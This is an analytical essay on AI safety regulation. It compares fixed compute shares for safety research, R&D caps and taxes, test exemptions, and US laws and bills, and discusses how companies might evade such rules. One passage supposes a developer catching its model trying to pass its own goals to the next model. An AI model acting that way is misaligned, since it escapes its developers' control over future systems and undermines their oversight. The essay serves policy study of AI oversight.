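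Gan's model assumes that returns to safety compute diminish. Half of what a developer learns about safety requires no dedicated compute, because the developer learns it from sources such as its deployed models. The other half rises with the square root of safety compute:

rate of learning = ½ + ½ × √(new safety compute ÷ old safety compute)

On this assumption, using more than eight times the compute, 25 million hours instead of 3 million, would raise the rate of learning only from 1 to 1.94. That could still be worthwhile if the danger is great, but nobody has measured the real curve.

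A developer that runs out of good projects before it reaches the 25% minimum will probably fill the quota by repeating tests whose results are already settled. This wastes compute, even though it counts as safety research. Mandatory publication would help here too, because outsiders could see that the results were repetitive. Giving the surplus compute to outside researchers would be better, provided they had the staff to use it. The risk of such waste is a good reason to raise the minimum in stages and to stop if the additional projects are poor.

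### Caps and taxes on research

felipecalerof would limit research as a whole instead of reserving compute for safety. Each company would have a yearly cap on its total R&D compute and pay a tax that rises as it approaches the cap. A separate cap would limit any single training run. The total includes safety research, so nobody would have to divide research by purpose. Auditors would only have to separate R&D from other work, such as serving customers.

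A cap fixes the amount of research, which helps if a catastrophe could follow soon after some level of capability. A tax suits gradually growing harms better, because companies can continue the research they value most. Its effect weakens as companies become willing to pay more for compute, so someone would have to keep adjusting the rate.

Suppose the invented developer, which now uses 50 million hours for R&D, including failed runs, faces a cap of 40 million. It also owes a tax of $1 on each hour between 20 million and 30 million, and $2 on each hour above that. It would have to give up 10 million hours. At the cap it would owe $30 million in tax, and its last hour would cost $4 instead of $2. A safety test that used the last million hours would cost $4 million instead of $2 million, and would leave fewer hours for product research. Putting all research under one limit avoids arguments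 about labels, but it gives managers a new reason to cut safety work.

felipecalerof would offset this by raising the cap for companies with an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that a company can manage the risks of faster progress. If preparing the case took 1 million hours and earned the company an extra 3 million, it would have 2 million more for capability research. The company would then have a strong incentive to do whatever safety work the approver requires, but no incentive to do more. A lenient approver would speed up the research that the cap was supposed to slow.

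Companies might also write safety cases mainly to satisfy the approver. Mowshowitz raises this worry about mandatory risk reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubting that any specification could stop an unwilling company from gaming the report. Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's law and another that it actually follows.

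felipecalerof expects two kinds of evasion. A company could label its research as inference, but it would find that hard to do with a very large training run, so the cap on single runs serves as a backstop. It could also split itself into several companies, each with its own allowance, unless regulators counted related companies together. A further problem is that the cap would restrict only the largest developers while smaller ones caught up. Companies also learn from one another's research, so progress across the field might slow much less than the caps suggest. felipecalerof suggests that a cap on the whole field might be needed as well, though this would require someone to divide the allowance among competitors.

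### Exempting tests, or reserving compute for them

A limit on research could exempt safety tests so that a developer doesn't have to choose between a test and an experiment. The AI Futures Project considers such an exemption in another of its proposals, which would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Ideally, testing, safety research and monitoring would be exempt, so that safety staff could use the newest models. The project would drop the exemptions if they proved too complex or too easy to exploit.

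The most obvious way for a developer to evade the rules is to describe an experiment as a test. To make this harder, a regulator could exempt only fixed tests on finished models, and require the developer to keep the tasks and records away from product teams. The regulator could also limit the number of exempt hours. The invented developer's trimmed tests take 677,000 hours. If it could exempt up to 1 million, it could disguise at most 323,000 hours of other work, which is less than 1% of its capability research. This limit would be too low in a year when the developer needed a large worst-case test, so it should be able to apply for more hours.

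The AI Futures Project suggests another way to separate the two kinds of research. Developers could do safety research only on the compute allocation whose results they have to publish. Auditors would then mostly check where a job ran. This would work badly for tests that must stay secret, so those would still need an exemption that auditors supervised.

A regulator could instead require developers to reserve a fixed share of each training run for evaluation. A 5% share of the invented developer's 10 million hours of final training would provide 500,000 hours for tests. Evaluators would know their budget before training began, and managers couldn't cut it when a release was late. The rule would also be simple to audit, because large training runs are relatively easy to measure.

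However, the compute a test needs depends on the question it is meant to answer and has little to do with how much compute went into training. Showing that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. A model trained on a stronger model's output might be dangerous after relatively little training, and its reserve would be tiny. A developer could also shrink the reserve by dividing a training run into stages and counting only the last stage's compute. It could then use the remaining reserve on easy tests that its earlier models had already passed.

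Regulators could deal with the first evasion by counting every stage that contributed to the released model, and with the second by letting outside evaluators choose how to use part of the reserve. But a reserve can't replace a requirement to answer specific safety questions. The EU Code's requirement for "adequate" evaluation compute is harder to enforce than a reserve but closer to what a test needs. A combined rule could guarantee a minimum reserve and require more compute whenever a test is inconclusive.

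### Who should give up the compute?

Gan models whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In the scenario, one developer advances from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. This takes 18 months at full speed. Capability research starts with 50% of compute, customers with 45% and safety with 5%, and total compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that the pace of research and the value customers receive both rise with the square root of compute.

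The regulator wants to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI. In the main case, it can take away at most 11.5% of the service customers would have received during the 18 months.

If customers give up compute, they get less service now but capability arrives on schedule. If capability research gives it up, safety researchers have longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives. In the main case, each unit moved from research therefore reduces the danger by 25% more than a unit moved from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the chips that capability research will release when it finishes, and the cost of that wait depends on how many of those chips they can use. Gan measures it by the jump in service at the end:

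jump = √(customers' share afterwards ÷ customers' share before) − 1

When customers have given up as much compute as the regulator allows, their share is 35.2%. The jump would be 64% if they could use 95% of compute afterwards, but 13% if they could use only 45%. Capability research is the better source of compute when the jump is below 34%, which means customers' later share would be below 63.5%. Customers should therefore provide the compute if they could soon use most of what research releases; otherwise, some should also come from research.

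This 63.5% is a share for customers after the work is finished. Gan compares a different figure, a 64% research share, with Anthropic's accounts. Above that 64%, research is the cheaper source regardless of what customers can use later.

The threshold moves a long way when Gan changes the assumptions.

| Change to the main case | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| The pace of research responds less to compute (exponent 0.3 instead of 0.5) | 98.2% |
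| The pace of research is proportional to compute | 41.1% |
| The value of extra service falls faster (exponent 0.25 instead of 0.5) | 239.9% |
| The value of extra service falls more slowly (exponent 0.75) | 42.9% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| The regulator can take 34.5% of customers' service | 106.5% |
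| The period lasts 9 months, or 36 | 60.6%, or 60.9% |

Above 95%, capability research is the cheaper source even if customers could use every chip it released. Below 45%, customers are the cheaper source even if they could use none of the chips that research released. Both outcomes are possible under the assumptions Gan tests. Which one holds depends most on the value of extra service. Gan cites short-run estimates of how demand for tokens responds to price, which imply that this value falls very quickly. That would strongly favour taking the compute from research, though customers may respond more over a longer period.

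The invented developer uses 45% of its compute for capability research. Between 42% and 64%, Gan's answer depends on what customers could use later, so the developer would need to know whether its training chips could serve customers. If it took the 22 million extra safety hours entirely from customers, they would keep 23 million hours. In Gan's main case, once customers are down to about 22% of compute, research becomes the better source of any more, even if customers could use everything research released. The AI Futures Project's minimums would instead take all the reassigned compute from research and give customers 25 million more hours. This would slow capability research a great deal, as the minimums are intended to do.

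Gan's risk figures are much less useful than the comparison of sources. The model starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce this chance to 40%. A result such as 58% for a policy follows from these assumptions and isn't a forecast. Starting from 25% lowers every risk figure but leaves the 63.5% threshold unchanged.

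### The case against fixed shares

Reserving a constant share of compute for safety may mean using it at the wrong time. In Gan's main case, taking a constant amount from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. A schedule that takes the same amount of service from customers but does more safety research early lowers it to 51.0%. Under that schedule, safety gets more than a third of compute at the start and 5% by halfway through the rise in capability. Early safety research protects against more of the danger still to come, and customers lose less when compute is taken early because models are worse and there are fewer chips.

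The AI Futures Project also objects to constant shares, but it wants more of the slowdown to come late. Under a constant share, most of the extra time comes while models are relatively weak. That time would be more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI can help researchers with alignment. Gan's main case leaves out AI's help because it assumes that safety research stays equally productive. Safety compute would grow relative to serving only if its productivity rose more than threefold over the period, and fast enough to outweigh the benefits of starting early. In the companion paper, Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. A regulator would need to measure that improvement before choosing a schedule.

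Fixed shares also stay the same whatever safety research finds. Suppose a developer catches its model trying to give the next model its own goals. The AI Futures Project would want the company to withdraw the model until it had a good remedy, but the company could keep using the model and still meet both minimums. In the long run, the group therefore prefers a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. Companies could then move faster when they had good evidence of safety, and they would have a reason to use safer methods that take more compute.

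A risk limit can cause much longer delays than fixed shares. Gan explains in the companion paper that fixed shares determine when capabilities arrive but leave the risk uncertain, while a risk limit controls the risk but leaves the delay uncertain. If safety research proved unproductive, a strict limit could hold up development for years. That might be the right outcome, but a government worried about foreign rivals would probably relax the limit.

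Ending a fixed-share rule could be dangerous because developers could quickly move compute back to capability research. The invented developer would have 95 million hours a year in serving and safety, and returning to 45 million hours of capability research would increase capability compute ninefold almost at once. felipecalerof calls this kind of stored-up progress an overhang and warns that a short slowdown may only postpone development and then make it faster. Raising the limit gradually would make the jump smaller, and regulators could tighten the limit if tests showed new dangers.

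The best argument for fixed shares is that they leave less room for favouritism and pressure. They apply equally to every leading company. With subjective risk assessments, a government could punish a company it disliked, and companies would press assessors to call their models safe. A missed minimum is easier to prove than a biased judgement, at least when the categories are clear.

Gan finds that a regulator usually loses little by fixing the shares early, but compares only constant rules, so the finding doesn't show that a constant share is as good as a changing one.

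A small minimum share of compute for safety, perhaps 5%, seems easier to justify than a permanent 25%. It would guarantee safety researchers some compute when chips were scarce, and misclassifying work would do limited harm. Required evaluations should get compute beyond this minimum, in amounts based on the questions they have to answer. If the minimum also had to cover them, a year with many tests would leave little for research.

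### What laws and bills require

Existing US laws mostly leave companies free to decide how to divide their compute. *United States*, Tam's summary of American requirements, describes laws in four states, and none of the requirements it describes sets a share of compute for safety. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the authorities. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's law covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

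Federal policy has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls. Gan notes that the accord doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety research or whether it should come from customers or capability research.

Congress is considering stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its original version, which legislators have since revised, included requirements for independent audits, incident reports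 and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. A regulator might use that power to restrict research compute, but the comparison doesn't mention any requirement to separate safety from capability.

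Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require testing, public reports and regular outside reviews. The framework behind it would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. Such a law could leave compute allocation to companies, but whether it covers a company could still depend on how that company accounts for its compute. A company below the revenue limit but near the spending limit would have a reason to classify some of its research as something else.

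Amodei has gone further than the draft bill. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes the last as safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further. The five principles govern when a company may build or use a model, but don't include a minimum share of compute for safety.

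The speed limit depends on separating safety research from capability research. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic's wording, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), bars the new model from "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". This classifies work by its stated purpose, so safety researchers could use the model at once, even if their results later helped a product. A team could also get around the wait by describing its project as safety research, though evaluators inside the company could check such descriptions.

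Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short. If dangerous AI were six generations away, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the rule would add at most 84 days in total. The wait that Amodei recommends for legislation would add 12 to 18 months. Both delays would probably be shorter in practice, because the company could continue its research with older models while it waited.

Anthropic has also postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times, Amodei says the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security problems. A delay can therefore free both staff and chips for safety work, while a rule reserving a minimum share of compute for safety would not guarantee the staff.
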